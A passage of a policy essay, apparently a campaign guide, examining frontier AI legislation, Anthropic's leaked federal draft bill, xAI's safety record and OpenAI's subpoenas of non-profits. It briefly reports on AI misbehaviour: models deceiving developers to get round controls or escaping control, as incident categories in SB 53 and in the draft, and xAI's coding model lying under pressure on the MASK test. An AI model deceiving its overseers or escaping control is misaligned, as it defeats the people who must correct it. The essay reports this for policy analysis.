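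Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy work, told Ryan that the Illinois audit was like a yearly car inspection, while the Massachusetts evaluations were like taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months. OpenAI also warned that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could help prevent the harms lawmakers feared. But the amendment schedules evaluations without making releases wait for them, and the state couldn't use the findings to halt development. Any delay would have to come from the work of dealing with evaluators. That work could be considerable, but it's a much weaker reason to object.

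Google made the better complaint that no testing standards exist yet, so neither labs nor evaluators could be sure what counts as compliance. Under the amendment, evaluations could begin in January 2027, while the Attorney General would have a year to produce a plan that includes standards for qualifying evaluators. The sponsors could address this by making the first round a trial without penalties, or by letting the Attorney General issue temporary standards first.

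Funding independent evaluators is also difficult. The amendment bars evaluators from depending financially on a lab, but lets the lab pay them if no other funding exists. Evaluators must tell the Attorney General where their money comes from and what other work they have done for the lab. These disclosures would at least let outsiders test the complaint that Anthropic and its associates helped fund the small field that evaluators come from.

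Anthropic's support deserves credit in a graded campaign, because the company would face frequent outside judgements that it doesn't control. But it probably has less to change than its rivals, since it already writes the reports. In early September a conference committee still had to decide whether to keep the provisions, and neither the House nor Governor Maura Healey had agreed to them. New legislative rules allowed such bills to pass after the usual end-of-July deadline (Healy, 2026, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*).

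### When a lab rewrites the policy that binds it

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, but the developer can rewrite that framework without anyone's approval. If the change is material, the developer has to publish it with a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 would not have stopped a company from removing a safety promise from its legal framework. If a lab's framework had contained a promise to pause like the one in Anthropic's 2023 RSP, continuing to train without the required safeguards would have been a violation. But if the lab had dropped the promise even a day earlier, it would have owed the public only an explanation. Anthropic dropped its RSP pledge on 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect.

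In its endorsement, Anthropic argued that without SB 53, competition could push labs to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. The law does protect disclosure, but it gives much less protection to the safety measures themselves. A lab can no longer remove an important rule from its framework and leave critics to find the change by comparing versions, which was one of Samin's complaints about the RSP.

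A law that requires labs to follow their own frameworks may also reward vagueness. If one lab promises to test its models every three months and another promises to test them "regularly", and both wait five months, only the first has clearly broken its framework. The first lab runs a greater legal risk because it made a promise that people can check. A lab could also keep its boldest promises in a separate document that the law doesn't require it to follow.

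Campaigners can reduce these problems by writing the most important duties into the statute, so that a company can't revise them. For the remaining duties, a bill could require a lab to give notice before weakening its framework and to wait until an outside evaluator has commented. Either provision would also make a lab's support for the bill more informative, since the lab would be giving up some freedom to change its policies later.

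### How high the floor is

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a Washington think tank's analysis covering the period to June 2026, found that modest state bills close to industry practice had become law while the most demanding ones had failed. This is good evidence that the approach gets bills passed, but not much evidence of whether the resulting laws are strong enough.

The best grade for existential safety in the Future of Life Institute's latest index was a D+. If lawmakers wrote the best lab's plans into law and every company complied, the whole industry would get a D+, which would still be an improvement for the six labs that got an F.

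SB 53 also sets a low floor through its narrow definition of a critical safety incident. Unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control over a model count only if they lead to death or injury. The other two categories are actual catastrophic harm and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 would probably not have qualified unless they had injured someone or the models had deceived the company in that way. Anthropic disclosed them anyway, but a floor is meant to bind labs that would not disclose such incidents voluntarily.

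Copying a lab's practices into law also gives the lab influence over what counts as reasonable. SB 53 requires each framework to explain how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", so companies help set the standard by which others judge them. A lab that supplied the model for a law can more easily persuade lawmakers that further requirements are excessive, and its rivals can say that the law was built around one competitor's practices. Drafters can limit both problems by taking each duty from whichever lab does it best and asking people outside the industry what all the labs have missed.

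### Enforcement

Of the three enacted laws, only California's could have led to a fine for a lab in 2026, because New York's and Illinois's take effect in January 2027. A lawsuit by California's Attorney General would normally be public, but outsiders will find it hard to see how well the rest of the system works, because the state's public records law doesn't apply to incident reports, summaries of internal risks or whistleblowers' reports. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General must publish yearly reports of anonymised and combined information.

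States can also act under older consumer protection laws, which don't rely on a company's own account of how it manages catastrophic risk. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under such laws, alleging that its chatbot had harmed children and deceived adults, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. The next frontier bill could make SB 53's approach easier to judge by requiring the state to publish each incident report and name the lab, after a delay and with security details removed.

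## Checking whether a lab's federal proposal turns the floor into a ceiling

Once a few states have passed laws on frontier AI, a lab that supported them may propose a federal law. Campaigners have good reasons to welcome one, because Congress can pay for expert staff, draw on the intelligence agencies and create a national regulator. But such bills often preempt state laws, and if the federal rules are weaker than the state rules they replace, the public loses protection.

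The gain in coverage is smaller than it looks, because frontier labs sell their models everywhere and a strict law in one large state affects what they do in the others. Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) argues that state laws increasingly work as national standards. The blogger lockestep1776 points out in *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine* that a lab covered by both California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents and New York's 72-hour one will have to meet the shorter. If Congress chose 15 days and barred states from setting a different deadline, that lab would have five times as long to report.

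Supporters of preemption often overstate the patchwork of state rules by counting bills that were only introduced. According to Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth*, states considered 1,136 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 136, of which only 26 regulated private companies' development or use of AI. lockestep1776 makes the better argument that a lab trains a frontier model once, in one place, and serves it everywhere, so developing one isn't a local matter. This supports having federal rules but doesn't justify accepting weak ones.

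In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) looked at how Congress treated earlier technologies and found that it doesn't usually preempt state law without putting something in its place. They think a deal is most likely when companies fear a growing number of state requirements more than any single federal one. Every state law therefore gives campaigners something to trade, and they have to decide what they would accept in exchange.

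### Anthropic's position before the leak

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, with no federal rules in exchange. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) cites people who said Anthropic lobbied members of Congress against it and angered White House staff. Dario Amodei called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" in the New York Times, according to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push to stop states from regulating AI*. The moratorium failed in the Senate by 99 votes to 1. Its supporters then tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, but gave up.

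Anthropic was open to preemption in principle. In the same essay, Amodei accepted that a national transparency standard could later override state measures, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency, argues against Trump bill's decade-long state regulatory freeze*. When the company endorsed SB 53 that September, it still said federal rules would be better than "a patchwork of state regulations", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*.

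President Trump tried to act without Congress in December 2025. His executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a law under which states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", though they could still enforce general laws that prohibit fraud and protect children and consumers (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation power*, 2026).

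The first serious offer of federal rules in exchange for preempting state laws came in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It included a three-year ban on state laws about AI development (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but judged in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting.

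Anthropic (2026) published its own proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, that June. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. They would also publish risk reports every six months and hire an independent evaluator to review them. The government would have some way to block or deter the release of dangerous models.

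Anthropic was now setting stricter conditions for preemption than in 2025. It wrote that Congress should not override state law without a federal regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Even then, Congress should override only state rules on the functions it had expressly taken over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk. States would keep their other powers, and obeying the federal law would not shield a lab from lawsuits.

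### The leaked draft

On 16 October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a draft bill, and the company confirmed it the same day, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company had written the framework up as legislative language for a few congressional offices that wanted to see it. He said the draft left out some things Anthropic would eventually like in law.

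That explanation is why the framework is the fairest standard for judging the draft. The table relies on Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI models*, which follows Politico's report, and on published comments by Bullock and by Nathan Calvin, who worked on SB 1047.

| Subject | Framework, June 2026 | Leaked draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
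| State law | Preemption only in return for a federal regime at least as strong as the framework; state statutory and common-law claims survive | Overrides state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports; Calvin says it also restricts state court orders |
| Blocking a model | A range of options, including emergency measures that lapse if a court does not uphold them | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C.; no other agency may halt a model by itself |
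| Danger required | A significant risk of catastrophic harm in any of the four categories | A foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping control |
| Evaluators | Suggests government licences, ratings and, in high-stakes cases, random assignment | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department; labs may pay them if the fee doesn't depend on the result; Bullock notes that they need no licence |
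| Updating the rules | Yearly review of which developers are covered; possibly wider rule-making, with safeguards | Almost no rule-making power, according to Bullock |

The draft overrides state law on three subjects, which are close to those the framework had said Congress might take over. The FRONTIER Act names the same three. Anthropic departed from its framework by asking for preemption without offering federal rules as strong as those it had earlier set as a condition. On these terms, the draft would probably have cancelled Illinois's yearly audits. It would also have blocked the independent evaluations in the Massachusetts bill, which Anthropic had publicly supported.

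Calvin found a second departure. He read one provision as barring states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model's development or use, even to protect their citizens from imminent catastrophe. On his reading, only the federal government could order a suspension. The framework had promised to leave state legal claims alone, but Anthropic had worried about state court orders since SB 1047.

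Cimino replied that Anthropic had always wanted preemption to be narrow and had said since 2024 that only "a very strong federal standard" could justify it. He said the draft let states keep their laws on child protection and whistleblowers and their common law on liability. He also said Anthropic would revise it to make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. He argued that some members of Congress won't vote for any safety law unless it limits regulation somewhere. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, welcomed the promised revision but answered that this draft was not a very strong standard. He is right, so the draft doesn't meet Anthropic's own condition for preemption. Cimino's account of Anthropic's past position is also generous to the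 company, since the standard Amodei was prepared to accept in 2025 covered only transparency.

The second dispute was about how the government could stop a model. According to Calvin, the Commerce Department would have to show in detail that nothing short of blocking the model could prevent an imminent catastrophe, and the judge would not have to defer to its findings. The judge would also have to consider the harm to the developer, but would not be required to consider the harm of leaving the model running. Calvin thought these requirements would make a blocking order harder to get than it is under existing law.

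Cimino said Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly, as they can over urgent workplace or chemical hazards, but that a power to halt models also needed safeguards against abuse. Mowshowitz objected that workplace and chemical hazards are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He added that even under workplace safety law, officials can get a temporary order without first notifying the company. He wants the government to be able to take a model down before arguing the case in court.

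Anthropic's fear of abuse has some basis. The Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February 2026. In June it used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend two of its models for nearly three weeks (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*). Mowshowitz himself calls that episode terrible and ad hoc. But the framework already contained a reasonable compromise, an emergency block that ends after a set period unless a court upholds it. Anthropic could have put that in the draft. Cimino also said the new power would not replace export controls or other national security authorities. That is hard to reconcile with a clause barring every other agency from halting a model, so the draft should specify which of those authorities would survive.

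The draft took its thresholds from California law, as Cimino said, but SB 53 uses them to define the risks that a lab must plan for and report. The draft uses them to limit when the government may intervene, and it also requires the danger to be imminent. Officials who expected a model to help criminals kill 40 people and cause $900 million of damage could not have it blocked under the draft. The draft also covers fewer kinds of danger than SB 53, which includes chemical and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones.

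Cimino conceded it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". Mowshowitz thinks it was always reasonable to call California's thresholds too high, and that events such as the break-in at Hugging Face have made lower ones politically possible. Under the draft, a break-in like that would justify a block only if officials could show it was about to lead to something far worse.

The choice of evaluator deserved more attention than it got. A lab would choose its own evaluator from the register and could pay it, and the evaluator would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about any imminent danger it found. Mowshowitz points out that this evaluator might be the government's only source of information from inside the lab. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he quotes Bullock's worry that unlicensed evaluators will compete to offer labs the cheapest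 and least troublesome audit. The framework had already warned of this "evaluator shopping" and suggested assigning evaluators at random. Bullock also found that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act by employing auditors continuously and giving them better access to information.

### Better than nothing, or worse

Safety advocates disagreed about the draft partly because they compared it with different things. Bullock called it "pretty reasonable" and more than any other frontier lab had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rule-making and emergency shutdowns. Calvin compared it with existing law and concluded that passing it would leave people less protected. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agreed with Calvin that the draft would make it harder for courts to stop a dangerous model. Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, noted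 that the draft was weaker than some state laws on reporting deadlines and the types of risk covered. He argued that by Anthropic's June standard, it should have contained no preemption.

Calvin's comparison matters most for a campaign deciding whether to support a bill, because it addresses whether the public would be safer after the bill passed. Based on the published descriptions, a campaign should have opposed the draft unless Anthropic removed the limits on state courts and made the federal blocking power much easier to use.

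The critics also disagreed about motive. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's policy team had put business interests and political risk ahead of safety. The journalist Kelsey Piper concluded that the company was above all terrified of giving the executive branch a flexible power to stop it. Her explanation fits the events of February and June. Bullock accepted that someone who took safety seriously might limit powers that a hostile president could abuse. A campaign can ask for better text without deciding what Anthropic's motive was.

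Anthropic may have affected another federal bill too. According to Punchbowl's sources, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill on the risks of advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold (Newsquawk, *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to proposing a bill*, 2026). The report doesn't show whether Anthropic thought the bill too strict or too weak, so it isn't evidence of either.

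### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's second essay on slowing AI development, published on 30 November, sets out five principles for legislation:

1. Labs must assess a new frontier model's risks before they train it or use it internally, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, must test models and audit labs, and the government may block a model that poses an unacceptable risk.
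3. Every frontier company must accept embedded evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to do.
4. Labs must observe a waiting period before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
5. An agency must set safety and security requirements for each level of capability, and block models that reach a level without meeting them.

These principles largely answer the objections. Under the fifth, as Hot Air noted, the government would no longer have to show that a catastrophe was imminent. The second would let it block training and internal use as well as release, through an administrative process defined by law. Evaluators would come from the government or hold a government licence, which addresses Bullock's complaint. But Amodei leaves open who would assign an evaluator to a lab, and a licensed evaluator that depends on a lab for its next contract still has a reason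 to be lenient.

Amodei wrote that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further "in most areas". He also wanted to leave existing liability law untouched. Mowshowitz strongly agreed in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but said he would allow preemption of frontier rules only in the narrowest of windows. A bill could still fit both of Amodei's phrases if it stopped states from regulating the draft's three areas (disclosure, audits and incident reports) but left them free to regulate everything else.

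Amodei was also giving up something that had become harder to get. Democrats were about to take over the House in January, and on 19 November Trahan had called for "floor preemption", which would leave stronger state laws in place. Amodei's new position is welcome, but he took it after the politics had shifted in that direction.

Other critics don't think better drafting would be enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* (2026) reported that safety experts thought the plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar responded to the plan by promoting a bill, written with Senator Bernie Sanders, to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Mowshowitz, whose doubts are more practical, could not see how to specify a risk report that would be difficult for a lab determined to game the rules. He pointed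 out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its RSP, so the policy it files under the law is not the one it presents as its real commitment.

### The allegation about California and New York

Mint reported that CAIS, which published the MisAnthropic Statement, accused Anthropic of seeking to weaken the two states' bills and suggested that the company was two-faced. The evidence for each point differs between the two states.

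Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 proves the first claim for California in 2024. But the letter is public, so it is poor evidence that Anthropic said one thing in public and another in private. The 2025 record favours Anthropic. It endorsed SB 53, and no public document shows that it asked for the earlier cuts to the bill's penalties.

There is less evidence from New York. When the RAISE Act was before the governor in 2025, Jack Clark said Anthropic had given feedback on it and still had concerns, including unclear definitions. A year later, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* counted the act among the laws Anthropic had helped to pass. Both statements could be true, because New York had replaced much of its bill with California's milder text in between. That would mean Anthropic helped to pass the law only after it became weaker. But nobody has published the company's feedback, so it isn't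 clear whether Anthropic asked for those changes or just preferred the result.

The evidence about Anthropic's lobbying in Washington conflicts. Mikhail Samin's unnamed sources say the company lobbied privately for preemption, while Albergotti's say it lobbied privately against the moratorium in 2025. Both accounts could be true, because Anthropic opposed preemption without federal rules but accepted it with them. The leaked draft is the critics' best document. In June, Anthropic said publicly what Congress would have to enact before overriding state law, and by October it was privately offering lawmakers to accept preemption if they enacted less than that. A campaign that wants to show a gap between Anthropic's public statements and its lobbying should start with that draft, though CAIS's allegation doesn't rest on it.

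### Comparing a lab's text with its speeches

- List every state duty that the bill would cancel, and next to each write the federal duty that replaces it, with its deadline and penalty. Wherever the second column is empty or weaker, the bill sets a ceiling.
- Compare the bill with the lab's own published conditions for preemption, and ask the lab to explain each difference in writing.
- Check what happens to state courts as well as state legislatures. A bill can leave a state's laws in place and still stop its judges from suspending a model.
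- If the bill protects "more protective" state laws, find out who decides which laws qualify. A state may have a longer reporting deadline but a larger fine.
- Take a real incident, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, and follow it through the bill. Who would have noticed it, who chose and paid that person, what would officials have had to prove, and how long would the model have kept running?
- See who writes the safety standards and who can update them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, makes it a minimum condition in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that developers don't set them alone.
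- Ask the lab to publish the drafts and comments it sends to lawmakers. If it refuses, give its speeches less weight.

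## Dealing with a declared ally whose own lab lags: Elon Musk and xAI

Anthropic's leaked draft was a weak bill from a lab with a better safety record than most. Campaigners face the reverse problem with Elon Musk. He has warned about AI for years and supported SB 1047 when most other lab leaders opposed it or hedged, but his lab, xAI, has one of the worst safety records of any frontier lab. Whether campaigners count xAI as an ally depends on whether they judge it by what Musk says or by what the lab does.

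### Musk's support for SB 1047

On 26 August 2024, two days before the California Assembly voted on SB 1047, Musk wrote on X that "California should probably pass" the bill. He said it was a tough call that would upset some people, and that he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years (Fortune, 2024).

Musk hedged, but he supported the bill more clearly than Dario Amodei, who had written to Governor Newsom five days earlier without asking him to sign it. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025) lists Musk as endorsing the bill, Anthropic as neutral on its final version, and Google and Meta as opposed. On public statements alone, xAI would have ranked ahead of its main rivals.

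Like Amodei's letter, the post gave the bill's sponsors an answer to the labs that opposed it. A letter from xAI would have been more useful, because Musk wrote in his own name and didn't say whether xAI could meet the bill's requirements or would follow any of them voluntarily.

Opponents could also question his motives. xAI was just over a year old and competing with OpenAI, which Musk sued in 2024, so he might have gained from a law that slowed bigger rivals. OpenAI has made similar accusations about the lawsuit. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote in October 2025 that Musk was trying to damage the company "for his own financial benefit" (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*). In April 2026, Kwon told the attorneys general of California and Delaware that Musk had repeatedly tried to seize control of OpenAI's non-profit "for his personal gain" (Bloomberg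 Law, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware*).

Neither remark was about SB 1047, which would probably have covered xAI's largest models too. If Musk wanted to burden his competitors, he was accepting the same burden. A campaign can quote him without settling his motive, but it should expect opponents to bring it up.

### What xAI did

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, xAI and 15 other companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would adopt policies with "red lines" for dangerous models. xAI published a draft in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The company set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version. *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) cites the Midas Project's observation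 that it missed that date. The fuller framework (xAI, 2025) is dated 20 August, 102 days after the company's own deadline and, by Model Republic's count, six months after the one agreed in Seoul.

While the framework was overdue, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, the safety report that other leading labs normally publish with a new model. In *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, Nolan (2025) contrasted the release with Musk's past claim that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

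xAI's safety framework set a 50% limit on how often a model could give dishonest answers in MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. A week later, the company broke that limit by releasing Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, according to the LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. xAI didn't directly acknowledge the breach. It argued that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous fields, and that few people would use a coding model as a general assistant. The first reason has some force, but the second is odd, because a dishonest model that writes and runs code has more ways to escape control than one that only chats.

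Grok also posted antisemitic messages on X in July 2025, some of them praising Hitler, and xAI apologised. By January 2026, when The American Bazaar reported on bans of Grok and fears about deepfakes, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot after people used it to make sexualised images of real women and of children. These failures differ from the catastrophes SB 1047 was meant to prevent, but they give a campaign little reason to trust xAI's pre-release checks.

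xAI's record on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more mixed. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which matters most to a campaign about catastrophic risk. In July 2025 xAI announced that it would sign only that chapter, saying that it "supports AI safety" but that other parts of the code and the EU's AI Act were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The European Commission says xAI will have to show in some other way that it meets the act's transparency and copyright obligations. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, while Meta is not listed as a signatory.

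Musk's support for SB 1047 didn't carry over to later state bills. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) recorded no public stance from xAI on New York's RAISE Act or federal preemption in summer 2025, or on SB 53 that November. xAI's silence on preemption was less harmful than Meta's lobbying for it. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's list of SB 53 supporters named Anthropic, which had hedged on SB 1047, as the frontier developer backing the bill. A campaign that had gone easy on xAI in the hope of lasting support would have gained nothing on that bill.

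xAI has published more since then. On 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) updated its framework and declared that it complied with the new law. In April it released xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), which covers malicious use and loss of control and reports tests of the model's abilities in weapons, hacking and manipulation. Another version of the framework, from xAI (2026), took effect on 30 June.

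The timing suggests that the law influenced xAI, but it can't have been the only cause, because the company was already publishing model cards in August 2025, soon after the criticism of Grok 4. More documentation hasn't yet made xAI a careful lab. It still received an F in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, though the index used evidence from before the latest framework.

### How campaigners treated xAI

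Musk's support for SB 1047 didn't stop watchdogs from criticising his company. In February 2025, less than six months after his post, The Midas Project (2025) named xAI, Meta and Mistral among the companies that had failed to keep every part of their Seoul promises. It warned that companies could gain a good reputation from such promises without keeping them. In May it drew attention to xAI's missed deadline.

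The Future of Life Institute had more reason to be gentle, since Musk donated $10 million to it in its early years. Yet in July 2025, its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) told xAI to assess risks more thoroughly, publish the results in its model cards, and bring its draft framework up to the standard of Anthropic's and OpenAI's. The same list included demands for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Graded treatment should work this way when the grader has ties to a lab's owner, because readers can compare what it asks of each company.

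Researchers at rival labs also criticized xAI after Grok 4's release. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the lack of safety documentation "reckless", according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. Boaz Barak of OpenAI pointed out that even Meta and the Chinese lab DeepSeek usually publish model cards. He also objected to Grok's "companion mode", which he thought would deepen users' emotional dependence on the chatbot. Both work for xAI's competitors, but anyone could check whether xAI had published a system card.

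It is harder to tell which groups held back from criticising xAI. A group campaigning for a bill may never mention xAI because it is protecting an ally, or because xAI has taken no position on the bill, so silence alone is weak evidence of an exemption. Better evidence would be a group that criticised other labs for missing system cards or broken deadlines but ignored the same faults at xAI.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

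In 2025, some campaigners found that a supposed connection with Musk could bring legal trouble even if they had never taken his money. Musk was suing OpenAI over its move away from its non-profit origins. Encode, which was not a party to the case, had filed an amicus brief supporting some of his arguments. OpenAI's lawyers began subpoenaing evidence from groups that had criticised the company's restructuring. At least seven non-profits received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

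The table draws mainly on Field and on Goldman's *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (2025). The request about Encode's founding comes from a San Francisco Standard report that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #15*.

| Recipient | What OpenAI asked for | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Encode and Nathan Calvin, its general counsel | Documents on any part Musk played in founding Encode; all communications about SB 53 | Musk doesn't fund Encode, so it would hand over nothing |
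| The Midas Project and Tyler Johnston, its only employee | Every donor, with dates and amounts; everything about OpenAI's governance and structure | Musk doesn't fund it, and it took in less than $75,000 the year before; it did not hand over everything requested |
| San Francisco Foundation | Its relationship with Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Meta; everything about OpenAI's structure | It has no relationship with Musk, as it had told OpenAI months earlier |

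OpenAI reportedly asked another group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, for its documents on SB 1047 and on AB 501, a bill that might have blocked the restructuring.

Kwon defended the subpoenas as a normal part of a lawsuit. He said Encode had taken Musk's side in court without fully disclosing its funding, and OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with a competitor. He said the other groups also seemed to oppose the restructuring and could in theory have had Musk's backing. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* quotes Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, accusing the groups of dodging the question of "who is really funding them".

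OpenAI could fairly have asked Encode a narrow question about Musk's money, but it is much harder to see why it needed Encode's communications about SB 53 to defend itself against Musk. OpenAI had its own interest in that bill. In a letter to Newsom's office, it had asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the EU code. Kwon said the company had not opposed SB 53 and had only suggested ways to harmonise it with other standards. Calvin thought OpenAI's proposal could have exempted it and other large developers from the bill's main duties. Under such a rule, xAI might have argued that signing one chapter of the EU code was enough to comply.

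The subpoenas produced little public evidence for OpenAI's suspicion that Musk or other billionaires were behind its critics. Goldman cites a San Francisco Standard report that OpenAI had offered little to support the idea. Calvin said in October 2025 that the company had not replied to Encode's refusal. However, an article republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reports that Encode has received money from the Future of Life Institute, where Musk is an adviser. This indirect link doesn't contradict Encode's statement that Musk doesn't fund it, but a group is better off disclosing such a link before an opponent finds it.

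In August 2025, a judge said the court was reconsidering its earlier decision to allow some of OpenAI's requests after seeing their scope. On 29 August, a magistrate judge postponed evidence-gathering on Musk's $97.4 billion offer for OpenAI and any part Meta played in it, according to *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025).

The groups suffered anyway. Insurers refused to cover the Midas Project, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Complying fully with its subpoena would also have exposed the Midas Project's confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. He spoke to the San Francisco Standard about the subpoena in September, but withheld many details until Newsom had signed SB 53 because he didn't want a feud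 with OpenAI to distract from the bill. Even Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great".

The Midas Project's public criticism of xAI in February and May didn't protect the group from the subpoena that arrived in August, but it did give Johnston a good answer to anyone who suspected him of working for Musk. Kwon based his case against Encode on the amicus brief, not on Musk's support for SB 1047. The brief was a much closer form of cooperation than quoting a post.

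### Using the statement without sparing the lab

A campaign can accept a useful statement without exempting the person who made it from its demands. In August 2024, SB 1047's sponsors could have said that Musk was right about the bill and that xAI should publish the safety framework it had promised in Seoul. Lawmakers would have heard his endorsement, and xAI would have faced the same demand as any other lab.

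A campaign that criticizes xAI might lose a powerful supporter. But Musk couldn't easily have taken back a public endorsement two days before the vote, and a campaign that stays quiet to keep him happy exempts xAI from criticism and gets nothing definite in return. If it wants more from him than a post, it should ask for something xAI can deliver, such as a letter in the company's name supporting the next bill.

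Closer cooperation needs more care. Encode had its own reasons to oppose OpenAI's restructuring and was entitled to tell the court. But a group should publish its links itself if it sides with Musk in a lawsuit, takes money from an organisation he advises, or has ties to xAI, as some people behind the MisAnthropic Statement do. It should also be able to cite times it held xAI to the standard it applies to other labs.

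In September 2026, after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Musk posted "Dario is right", ANI reported. Altman's reply had promised embedded evaluators at OpenAI, but Musk's post made no commitment for xAI. Under the same rule, a campaign could quote the post to lawmakers who think only Anthropic wants to slow down, and ask xAI when outside evaluators will start work there.

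## Working with lab employees

A campaign can seek help from a lab's staff as well as its owner. Employees can explain to lawmakers how their company tests its models, show that people in the industry disagree with its lobbyists, press their managers to change course, and report dangers that outsiders would never hear about.

In August 2024, two former OpenAI employees used their experience to answer the company's case against SB 1047. Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) contrasted OpenAI's opposition with Anthropic's willingness to negotiate, though they disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic had requested. They also pointed out that OpenAI claimed it already did most of what the bill required. A campaigner could have made the same points, but OpenAI couldn't easily say that its own former staff didn't understand the business.

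Current employees have more reasons to keep quiet. They have shares and friends at the company and have signed confidentiality terms. Some also believe they can do more good by keeping their managers' trust than by speaking in public.

Not every disclosure helps a campaign. Semafor reported that during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the White House was looking for a way to calm things down when someone leaked a memo in which Dario Amodei attacked OpenAI and called President Trump a petty dictator. The leak embarrassed Amodei and made a settlement harder, but the public learned little from it about the safety of Anthropic's models.

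### Four statements by lab staff

| Date | What the signers wanted | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Freedom to warn about AI risks | 13 current and former staff: 11 from OpenAI and 2 from Google DeepMind, one of whom had also worked at Anthropic |
| September 2024 | SB 1047 to become law | 113 current and former staff, including 19 then at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta |
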